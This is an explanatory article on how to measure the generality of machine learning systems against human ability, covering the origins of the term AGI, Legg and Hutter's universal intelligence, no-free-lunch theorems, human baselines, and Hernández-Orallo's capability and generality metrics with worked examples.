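# How to measure the generality of machine learning systems against the breadth of human ability

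## What does it mean to call a machine learning system general?

A machine learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It is general to the extent that it performs well on many different kinds of task. For decades, almost no systems did. Spam filters sorted mail and speech recognisers turned sound into text, but neither could do the other's task. Now a single large language model, trained on enormous amounts of text, can draft a contract, repair software, translate a letter and answer a question about medicine. Researchers have developed tests and statistics to compare this range of abilities with that of people.

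Part of the difficulty is that "general" can mean that a system does many tasks, that it copes with tasks nobody prepared it for, or that it can learn tasks it could not do at first. Humans mostly have these abilities together, so people rarely need to distinguish them in everyday speech, but a machine can have one without the others. *Generality* is how evenly a system's success covers the range of tasks under consideration. *Generalisation* is good performance on cases or tasks that differ from those in training.

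### A chess engine, a thousand-task model and a new employee

A system can have superhuman skill at one task and no breadth at all. A modern chess engine beats every human player, often in positions that have never come up in a game, so it generalises very well within chess. But it cannot play draughts. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) remark in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player of all time.

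A machine learning system can perform many tasks without being general. A model trained on a thousand tasks, from reading invoices to composing limericks, might still produce nonsense when a hospital asks it to draw up a rota for the night nurses, a task outside its training. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) describes a smaller version of this failure in a thought experiment. An engineer wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo, but decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and ends up with a machine that excels at both and fails at polo. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar objection to definitions that count tasks, arguing that a very large collection of narrow skills can come close to meeting such a definition and still lack whatever it was meant to capture.

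The third case is a woman who starts work at a hotel reception desk on Monday and is, by the hotel's standards, bad at the job. She can handle some new situations at once. She has never seen this particular guest shout about a double booking, but she has dealt with angry people before. She can't work out the booking software from skills she already has, so she has to learn it, and by the second Friday she has. A test on Monday morning would have given her a low score without measuring her ability to learn, which is what the hotel hired her for.

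The receptionist calmed the guest with skills she already had, but she had to learn a new one to use the software. That difference matters a good deal for language models. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note that many current systems learn only during training or "in context", meaning from the material in front of them while they work. The receptionist doesn't have to relearn the software the next day, but a model that figures out an unfamiliar form from instructions pasted into the conversation may have to figure it out again.

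### Where "artificial general intelligence" came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has carried this ambiguity from the start. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant machines that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that could take a person's place in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples run from managing a mine to planning a battle. Acquiring knowledge is on the list, but what mattered to Gubrud was whether the machine could fill the post, and he did not require it to master kinds of work that its makers had not foreseen. (When Burnell and colleagues quote the definition they leave out "industrial or military", which makes it sound wider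 than it was.)

The term in use today has a separate origin. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI", but Goertzel thought that title too controversial. According to his *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so"; the paper by Burnell and colleagues, which Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001. Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel heard about it only some years later. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but he had doubts about the word "general" because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

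In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) describe general systems, "loosely speaking", as having some self-understanding and self-control, and as able to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. Chess and medical diagnosis programs fall outside this definition, as "narrow AI". The opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, applies the standard to an older program, the General Problem Solver, which solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi by breaking a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle them. Pennachin and Goertzel found the program lacking because it did not learn.

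Later writers have used "general" to mean broad ability, the capacity to learn, or both. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial general intelligence* (2020) reports that Legg likes to describe AGI in two ways. The first emphasises breadth and compares AGI to a multi-tool that handles many problems without anyone having to design a new machine for each. The second emphasises learning and compares it to a companion to whom you could show a new card game, and who would ask questions and then play. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the subject, stress generalisation to fundamentally new areas. Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, leans towards breadth. Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* gives his idea of AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Levels of AGI, a 2023 Google DeepMind scheme, also leans towards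 breadth, which it rates as either narrow or general, according to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

Goldfeder and colleagues sort the published definitions by whether they require a system that can do tasks or one that can learn to do them. They prefer definitions based on learning because these provide a measure, the speed of adaptation to a new task, whereas definitions based on doing require an ever-growing set of tests. They are right about the ever-growing set, but the advantage of learning is smaller than it looks, because somebody still has to choose the new tasks, and a narrow choice would make a narrow learner seem more general than it is.

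Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that people are general at all. Pennachin and Goertzel had earlier made a more limited version of this point, observing that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem comes in a familiar social setting. Goldfeder and colleagues think it circular to define generality by what humans do and then treat humanity as the model of it. Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The reply is that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits people can solve only a small fraction of the possible problems. Measuring generality probably doesn't require settling this dispute, because human ability covers a wide and fairly well-studied range of tasks, which makes it a usable yardstick whether or not it is general.

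### The vocabulary of testing

Training data are the examples a system learns from, such as a million emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. A test case is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same mix of cases as the training data, like next week's email at the same company. It is *out-of-distribution* if it differs in some way that the training data did not cover, like email in a language absent from the training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates this with strings of letters. If a model has trained on APPL, then APPL itself is in-distribution, while APPY is out-of-distribution because it contains a letter that the training string lacked. PALP falls between them in novelty because it only rearranges familiar letters.

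The distinction matters because a system can get the right answers in training for the wrong reason. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained small models on artificial sequences in which a rule gave each token (a word-like unit) a role. It varied how strongly particular tokens were paired with particular roles, then tested the models with the pairings reversed. Only a model that had learned the rule, rather than memorised which token goes where, should pass this test. Models with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens did well when training had favoured no pairing, but failed the reversed test when every token had always appeared in the same role. Models with a larger vocabulary passed at every strength of pairing. More varied training data seems to have pushed them towards learning the rule.

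Such clean results need small models, because commercial language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to name anything that was certainly absent from it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) therefore used TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes. Unlike a model trained on the open internet, a model trained only on those stories has seen essentially no typos. The experimenters therefore knew that text with misspelt words was out-of-distribution for it, and they could control how far by changing the share of misspelt words.

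A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for instance 500 school mathematics problems scored by the share of correct answers. *Contamination* occurs when the test items, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data. This raises the model's score and makes it a poor measure of the model's ability. Burnell and colleagues therefore want test sets that stay private, and they point out that many good existing benchmarks are fully public.

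A score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same items. The *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions, and the choice of group can decide how a model compares. On a medical exam, a model might outscore most adults but trail most doctors. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine.

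Two statistics then show where a system stands among those people. Its *percentile* is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms, so a model that beats 840 people out of 1,000 is at the 84th percentile. The *standard deviation* measures how far scores typically lie from their average. IQ tests, for example, set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a person who scores 115 is one standard deviation above average and ahead of roughly 84% of the population. Raw marks and percentiles can give very different impressions. If nearly everyone gets between 96 and 99 out of 100 easy questions right, a model that gets 94 is only a few marks behind most people but near the bottom in percentile.

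Finally, a model is always tested through a *harness*, the software that controls its memory, its tools and the number of steps it may take. The same model may fail a long multiplication without a calculator and get it right with one. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures, as when a search engine turns a history quiz from a test of memory into a test of searching.

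### Why one average cannot show breadth

Suppose two systems take the same ten tasks. The first scores 60% on every task, and the second scores 100% on six and zero on four. Both average 60%, so a league table would rank them equally, although the second is useless for four kinds of work. The standard deviation across tasks shows the difference (zero for the first system, 49 percentage points for the second), but league tables seldom include it.

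The average also depends on which tasks the test writer chose. Each kind of task counts in proportion to how often it appears, so changing the mix can change a system's score even if the system stays the same. If the writer replaced three of the six tasks that the uneven system can do with three more of the kind it cannot, its average would drop from 60% to 30%. The even system may well stay at 60%, but only if it does as well on the new tasks, which we can't tell from the original ten scores.

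Dhar and colleagues make a related argument about difficulty. Two systems can have the same mean score when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The mean can't be used to tell them apart or to predict how they will perform when the tasks get harder. It is still easy to fall back on the average, and their paper does so in its first formal definition, which makes generality a model's expected performance across an environment of tasks. They later reject any rule that relies on the mean alone and turn to a formal measure based on how a system's success is spread over easy and hard tasks.

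## Is intelligence a matter of degree, and relative to what?

Researchers who measure intelligence mostly treat it as a matter of degree, like speed. But calling a runner fast means little without naming the distance and the other runners. A sprinter may be slow over a marathon, and the fastest member of a running club might finish last at the Olympics. Similarly, a score for an AI system means little unless readers know which tasks it covers, how much each task counts, how much time, computing power and experience the system gets, and which people or machines the system is compared with.

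Some researchers think measuring intelligence takes more than one scale. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, describe intelligence as a space of competencies, where one model may be more accurate than another but worse at judging when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers can describe two such models without deciding how much weight to give each competency, but they need those weights to rank the models overall.

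### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to answer this question for every possible task at once. They condensed earlier definitions into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and turned it into a formula.

In their framework, an agent takes actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent learns this after some rounds and changes its guess.

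An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight for that environment and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
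- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A row of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a trillion coin flips almost certainly have no short description.
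- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The environments could not all be weighted equally because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. 10 is the correct answer on an IQ test, and the weighting likewise favours agents that expect simple patterns.

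An environment can be complex without being difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine a world with very intricate rules that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, even if it does nothing. The weight of each environment in their measure depends only on the length of its shortest description, not on its difficulty.

The formula gives a scale with many degrees. An agent that acts at random sits near the bottom. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores badly, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and follows the table nine times out of ten. That learner would play chess very badly, but it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

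The basic learner also does poorly in some environments. In one, the agent gets a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The basic learner can't discover this because it ignores its last action, but a version with a longer memory can. In another, modelled on a playground slide, the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. Even the learner with the longer memory usually stays at the bottom, because it considers only the next reward, while a version that looks two rewards ahead climbs. At the top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights them by the same rule, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

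No computer can calculate K exactly either, so Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition, not a test. A tester could approximate it by generating random programs as environments and weighting the agent's results by program length.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

K depends on a choice by the tester that the formula does not show. How long a program has to be depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on the *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program and on which the tester measures the lengths.

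Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game, and two agents, each scoring 0.8 on one and 0.4 on the other. On a reference machine with built-in commands for walls and corridors, the maze might take 2 bits to describe and the card game 4, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/16. The agent that is better at the maze then gets a total of 0.8/4 + 0.4/16 = 0.225, and the agent that is better at the card game gets 0.4/4 + 0.8/16 = 0.15. On a machine with built-in commands for shuffling and dealing, the two lengths could be swapped, which would also swap the agents' totals.

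| Agent | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Score when the maze is simpler | Score when the card game is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agent | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| Card agent | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.225 |

The ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. They pointed out that changing the machine can lengthen any shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. But each bit added to K halves an environment's weight, so an imitation program of just 20 bits leaves room for the weight to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

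Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that even AIXI can score close to zero on some reference machines. Suppose AIXI's first action is "left". One can then choose a reference machine that gives 99% of the weight to an environment where starting with "left" earns no reward forever and any other first move earns full reward forever. AIXI scores at most 0.01 on this machine, while any agent that starts with "right" scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, comes close to the highest possible score on some reference machine.

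Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe how Markus Müller tried to find machines that other machines can easily imitate, but failed because the equations have no solution. One could require the reference machine to be easy to imitate on an agreed standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter's hope may still hold for ordinary machines and capable agents, but they did not prove it, and the score still depends on the choice of reference machine.

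*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to the weights even when the machine is fixed. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. An agent could therefore be helpless in nearly every environment and still score well. Legg and Hutter intend this, since they want simple regularities to count most, but it means that "universal" describes which environments are included better than it describes how much each one counts.

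*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a family of intelligence measures that differ only in how they weight environments. Each measure multiplies the agent's reward in every environment by a non-negative weight and adds up the results. Universal intelligence is the member of this family whose weights are 2^(−K). An ordinary benchmark average has the same form, with equal weights for the tasks in the benchmark and zero for everything else.

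### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

If all possible problems get equal weight, every learner is equally good, even though equal weights would seem the fairest choice. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved this in the 1990s, in what are called the no-free-lunch theorems. For example, suppose a hidden rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of three objects, and a learner has seen that the first two get 1. Two rules fit this evidence, one that gives the third object a 1 and one that gives it a 0. If both are equally likely, any prediction about the third object has a 50% chance of being right, whatever method the learner uses.

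Scientists often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the data and picking the method that predicts it best. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) shows that the theorems also apply to this choice. Averaged over all possible problems, with equal weights, a scientist who picks the method that predicts the held-back data worst does just as well on new data.

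The no free lunch theorems give equal weight to every conceivable rule, and nearly all of those rules have no pattern to learn. People sometimes cite the theorems as proof that no general-purpose learner can exist, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that this would make general intelligence futile, contrary to all experience. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives a bound on how common patterns would be under equal weighting: fewer than one in a thousand bit strings of a given length can be shortened by 11 bits or more. English text is much more compressible. Computers commonly store it at 8 bits per character, and Legg and Hutter report that the best compression programs of their day reduced it to about 1.5.

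If simple rules are more likely than complex ones, some learners are better than others. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves this for classification, using a weighting based on Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter give the same answer to critics who think the no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible, since their formula does not weight environments equally.

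Wolpert accepts that the real world may not be uniform, and says he never recommended the uniform distribution as a description of it. He argues that non-uniformity alone isn't enough to choose a learner. If one method beats another for some distributions of problems, it loses by a corresponding amount for the rest, so preferring it requires an argument about the particular distribution it will be used on. In his view, proofs that start from a preference for simplicity have assumed such a distribution. That is true, but the assumption seems reasonable, and scientists make a similar one whenever they trust cross-validation. The theorems rule out a learner that is better than others across all possible problems, weighted equally. They leave open how widely a system can succeed on problems that have some structure.

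### Limited knowledge and resources

AIXI has unlimited time to compute each move, which no real agent has. Pei Wang, an AI researcher who has worked on general systems since the 1990s, makes this difference central to his definition of intelligence, which is the ability to adapt to an environment while lacking sufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited memory and processing power, and it faces problems that can arrive at any moment, need an answer in time, and may be of a kind nobody planned for. A hotel receptionist with three guests waiting and unfamiliar booking software works under these conditions.

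Legg and Hutter reject the last part of Wang's definition, which refers to limited resources. They argue that if such limits are a basic fact of the physical world, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If some future computer escaped these limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting, extremely capable machines were intelligent. They add that people don't usually judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, people would not consider it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

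A machine that only looks up answers in a gigantic table could be intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition, but not under Wang's. Legg and Hutter say they do not care how a machine works, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Wang requires a machine to adapt, which this one never has to do. Real tables of that size are impossible, but a language model that has memorised many answers from its training data raises a milder version of the same problem. We cannot tell from its success on familiar questions which of the two definitions it satisfies.

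Legg and Hutter's formula favours agents that learn quickly from experience, because an agent that needs many mistakes to learn a game collects less reward. The AI researcher François Chollet later made this quality central to his own definition of intelligence. The formula ignores computing time, which matters when comparing real systems, because the scores of a model given an hour and a model given a minute are not directly comparable. Evaluators should therefore report resource limits alongside scores, whether or not those limits belong in the definition of intelligence.

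### Grading systems against people

Practical scales replace the infinite set of environments with human work. The best known is Levels of AGI, a 2023 Google DeepMind scheme by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others, which grades a system's performance and classes it as narrow or general. A general system is judged on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The lowest performance grade is "no AI", followed by "emerging", for systems at or somewhat above the level of an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and "superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The scheme rated the chess program Stockfish as a superhuman narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an emerging general one.

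A model will often rank lower among skilled adults than in the broader sample that Burnell and colleagues propose. For example, a model that translates clumsily from Finnish would outperform nearly everyone in the broader sample, because few people know any Finnish, but would rank near the bottom among people who speak it well.

The grid has six grades of performance but only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. A model that handles most office work could share a column with one that also composes music and proves theorems. A system earns a general grade by performing at that grade on most tasks, which does not settle how to count tasks. If "most" means more than half of a list, a tester can change the grade by splitting one item into five.

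In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel rate AI agents, meaning systems that act in pursuit of goals, on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their generality scale rises in steps from agents built for a single task towards agents that can do the full range of human tasks. Separate ratings are useful because an agent can rate high on one property and low on another. A driverless taxi, for example, is highly autonomous but does little except drive. *Defining AI Agents* also treats being an agent as a matter of degree, but its five dimensions, which include autonomy and learning, do not include breadth of tasks.

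None of these scales requires a point at which a system suddenly becomes general, although some researchers argue on other grounds that there is one.

### Are people too specialised to be the standard?

All of these comparisons use human ability as the standard, and Goldfeder and colleagues are not the only researchers who object to this. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score very highly on universal intelligence compared with some learning algorithms. Much of the human brain processes information from the senses, which would help little in an arbitrary environment made of symbols.

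Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis argued publicly over this question in December 2025. LeCun said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems that are beyond them. Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, though he agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. LeCun replied that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, and that most of what a person could compute in principle would take far too long in practice.

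LeCun also calculated that nearly all possible yes-or-no visual tasks are ones that no brain could perform. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different signals. A task assigns an answer to every one of them, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. A brain has roughly 10^14 connections. At 32 bits per connection, there can be no more than about 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, which is a vanishingly small fraction of the number of tasks.

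The arithmetic is right, but it counts tasks the same way the no-free-lunch theorems do. Nearly all of those visual tasks are arbitrary lists of answers, with no rule connecting one signal to the next, and any machine small enough to exist would fail almost all of them too. The calculation proves that people are not universal, but it can't show whether they are more general than a chess computer, because both can do almost none of the tasks it counts.

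A month later, Majumdar (2026) made the argument more formally in *The Relativity of AGI*, which defines general intelligence by nine requirements, including breadth, transfer between tasks and robustness. Each holds only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Majumdar proves that the same agent can qualify under one distribution and fail under another by putting all the probability on a task the agent does well, then moving it all to a task the agent does badly. He concludes that the claim that a system is generally intelligent is undefined without a stated distribution.

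He also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but his theorem doesn't prove this. Suppose the breadth requirement lets an agent fail 5% of tasks, and it currently fails none. The agent stops meeting the requirement only if more than 5% of the probability moves onto tasks it fails. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent's failure rate is already at the limit. The theorem that no agent can be robust to every disturbance has a similar flaw, since its proof works only if the tolerated failure rate is zero. Small shifts may well harm real systems, but experiments would have to show this.

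Majumdar rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition for two reasons. People differ so much in upbringing, education and access to tools that "human" names no fixed level, and human competence fits the narrow range of tasks that people's surroundings have required of them. People fail at large-scale arithmetic, for instance, which is trivial for a machine. These are good reasons to reject an unspecified human level, but they don't count against using a specified sample of people who do specified tasks with the same time and tools, because that supplies the details Majumdar asks for.

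This is also the best reply to LeCun. In ordinary use, "general" seldom means "universal". A general practitioner treats many kinds of complaints but not all, and a general store does not stock everything. A machine can likewise be general relative to what people do, even if people do only a small part of what is conceivable. However, this measure leaves out abilities outside the human range. A system that could do only half of what people do, plus a thousand useful things that no person can, would be rated half general.

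### Generality without intelligence

If every score depends on a choice of tasks, the word "intelligence" may add nothing to it. Dhar and colleagues argue that AI testing often combines three assumptions: that systems should do well over a broad range of tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can stand for the rest, and that a real inner property called intelligence explains success. They keep the demand for breadth and drop the other two. In their thought experiment about robot athletes, one engineer acts on the third assumption by giving a robot a general "athletic intelligence" that is meant to make it good at handball, badminton and polo. The plan fails because the three sports require incompatible adjustments.

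The example assumes its conclusion, since a shared ability such as balance might help with all three sports. Their evidence from real models is better, though limited. Models that score higher on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning, do not always rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is a reason not to treat a puzzle score as a measure of usefulness, but it does not rule out a common ability behind the scores, because voters may also be rewarding a friendly tone or a tidy layout.

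A definition of generality that leaves out intelligence still has to weight tasks. Dhar and colleagues define generality as expected performance over an environment of tasks, so the probability of each task serves as its weight, as 2^(−K) does in Legg and Hutter's formula, and someone has to choose it. They ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but a sample can only be representative of some larger collection, such as the work of a hospital or the jobs in a national census.

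They also give a theorem that supports testing on many tasks: using n tasks instead of one should shrink the estimate's error by a factor of about √n, or tenfold for 100 tasks. This holds only if the tasks are drawn independently from the environment, and benchmark tasks rarely are, because people pick them by hand. Their derivation also contains a separate error term that depends on the number of tasks and does not shrink when each task has more questions. The term is missing from their final result but should be there, because a thousand more questions about handball would not show whether the robot can play polo.

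## Can generality be measured separately from capability?

An average score cannot show whether a system fails only on hard tasks or also on easy ones. Measuring that requires a second number, which should not rise simply because the system gets more tasks right.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) proposed two numbers, capability and generality, in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They computed both from a single curve that shows how an agent's success changes as tasks get harder, and tried the method on people, other animals and computer programs.

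### Why low variance is a poor measure

Generality could be measured by the variance of a system's scores across tasks, which is zero if the system does equally well at everything, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that this can mislead. They imagine two agents that each take six tasks of four questions and answer 62.5% of the questions correctly. One gets something right on every task and has a variance of 0.016. The other gets every question wrong on two tasks and has a variance of 0.203, so it looks far more specialised.

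Sorting the questions by difficulty rather than by task shows that the agent with two zeros does consistently well on easy questions and that its success drops sharply as they get harder. The agent with the even scores is as inconsistent on easy questions as on hard ones, and it gets every question in one of the four subject areas wrong. Its task scores did not show this gap because no task consisted of that area alone.

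Variance also depends on the size of the scores. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, gives the example of an agent that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 on four tasks and another that scores twice as much on each. The second agent's variance is four times as high, although the pattern of scores is the same. When questions are marked right or wrong, variance equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers, so it adds no information beyond p. Every system that gets 60% right has a variance of 0.24, whichever questions it gets right.

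*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) offered a partial solution by measuring variation separately at each level of difficulty. By this measure, an agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it is infinitely general, but so is an agent whose limit is difficulty 2. Distinguishing them requires a separate measure of capability.

### From one curve to two numbers

The 2021 method first gives each task a difficulty h between 0 and a maximum q. It then calculates everything else from the agent's results by arithmetic.

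- ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. A plot of ψ against h is its *agent characteristic curve*.
- Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh is the agent's capability, the area under the curve. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond has a capability of 4.
- M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh is the first moment, which counts each success in proportion to its difficulty.
- S = √(2M − Ψ²) is the spread.
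- 1/S is generality.
- γ = 1 − S²/(Ψ(q − Ψ)) is normalised generality, which runs from −1 to +1.

The formula for spread compares M with its smallest possible value for a given capability. M is smallest when the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none harder, so its curve is a single downward step. M is then exactly Ψ²/2, and the spread is zero. If the agent instead fails an easy task and solves a hard one, its capability stays the same, but M and the spread increase. Real curves usually slope, and Hernández-Orallo (2018) proved in *I.G*, an early draft of the theory, that if a curve falls in the shape of a normal distribution, its spread equals that distribution's standard deviation.

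Since 1/S is infinite for every perfect step and depends on the units of difficulty, γ is easier to read. An agent that solves the same share of tasks at every difficulty has S² = Ψ(q − Ψ), which gives γ = 0. An agent that solves only the hardest tasks has twice that value and gets −1, and a perfect downward step gets +1. (The published formula for γ contains a square root that must be a slip, because any agent that does better on easy tasks would then get the root of a negative number. Without the root, the formula gives the range that the paper states and simplifies to the one above.)

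### Four agents on one scale

Take a test whose difficulties run evenly from 0 to 10, three artificial agents and a reference person.

| Agent | What it solves | Capability Ψ | First moment M | Spread S | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to difficulty 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 60% at every difficulty | 6 | 30 | 4.9 | 0 |
| C | 90% of the easier half, 30% of the harder half | 6 | 22.5 | 3 | 0.625 |
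| Reference person | Everything up to difficulty 8 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 1 |

For C, the area is 0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 6, and the first moment is 0.9 × 12.5 + 0.3 × 37.5 = 22.5. The squared spread is therefore 45 − 36 = 9, and γ = 1 − 9/24 = 0.625.

B and C would rank equally by score, at 60% each, but C fails mostly on hard tasks, while B could fail at any difficulty. A solves the fewest tasks but is the easiest to use, because once it has solved a task of difficulty 3, its owner can safely give it any easier one. A is exactly as general as the reference person but half as capable.

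This use of "general" is narrower than the everyday one, because the formula does not include the kind of task. If the test consists only of chess problems, a chess engine can get a γ of 1. The programs at the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship had an average γ of 0.73 when Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used each opponent's final score as the difficulty of a game. A high γ is evidence of breadth only if the test includes many kinds of task at each level of difficulty, so that a system that cannot do one kind fails some easy tasks.

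Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also argue that limited resources favour generality. If difficulty reflects the effort a task takes, an animal or machine with fixed resources succeeds at the most tasks by covering the easy ones first, which produces a step. An animal that copes with two undemanding situations should thrive more than one that copes only with one demanding situation. The argument assumes that all situations are equally common and equally rewarding. This is often untrue of commercial software, where one hard task can be worth more than a thousand easy ones.

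### What the experiments found

The first experiment used Elithorn mazes, in which people trace a route through a lattice to collect as many yellow dots as possible. The experimenters gave 23 mazes to 496 people and rated each maze's difficulty from features such as its size and dot density. γ averaged 0.31, and about 13% of people had a negative value, meaning that they tended to fail on the easier mazes. The correlation between capability and γ was 0.03, so how much a person solved barely predicted how reliably they solved the easy mazes. This suggests that capability and γ can vary separately in people. However, 23 answers give only a rough estimate of a person's γ, and random error in the estimates pulls the correlation towards zero.

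The comparison of 48 people with 12 programs on letter series is more persuasive because the reason for the difference is visible. The task was to continue a series such as a, c, e, g or to fill a gap in one. The measure of difficulty was a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also takes computing time into account. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed this pattern and failed on simple series that did not. MagicHaskeller, which was not designed for letter series, scored in the middle of the human range on both capability and generality.

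Programs that gave the same letter every time mostly had low generality as well as low capability. The exception was the program that always answered "a", which looked more general because "a" was the solution to a few easy problems. With so few questions, a lucky guess on an easy one can change γ considerably.

Among the 48 people alone, γ averaged 0.45 and correlated with capability at 0.36, so better solvers tended to be more general.

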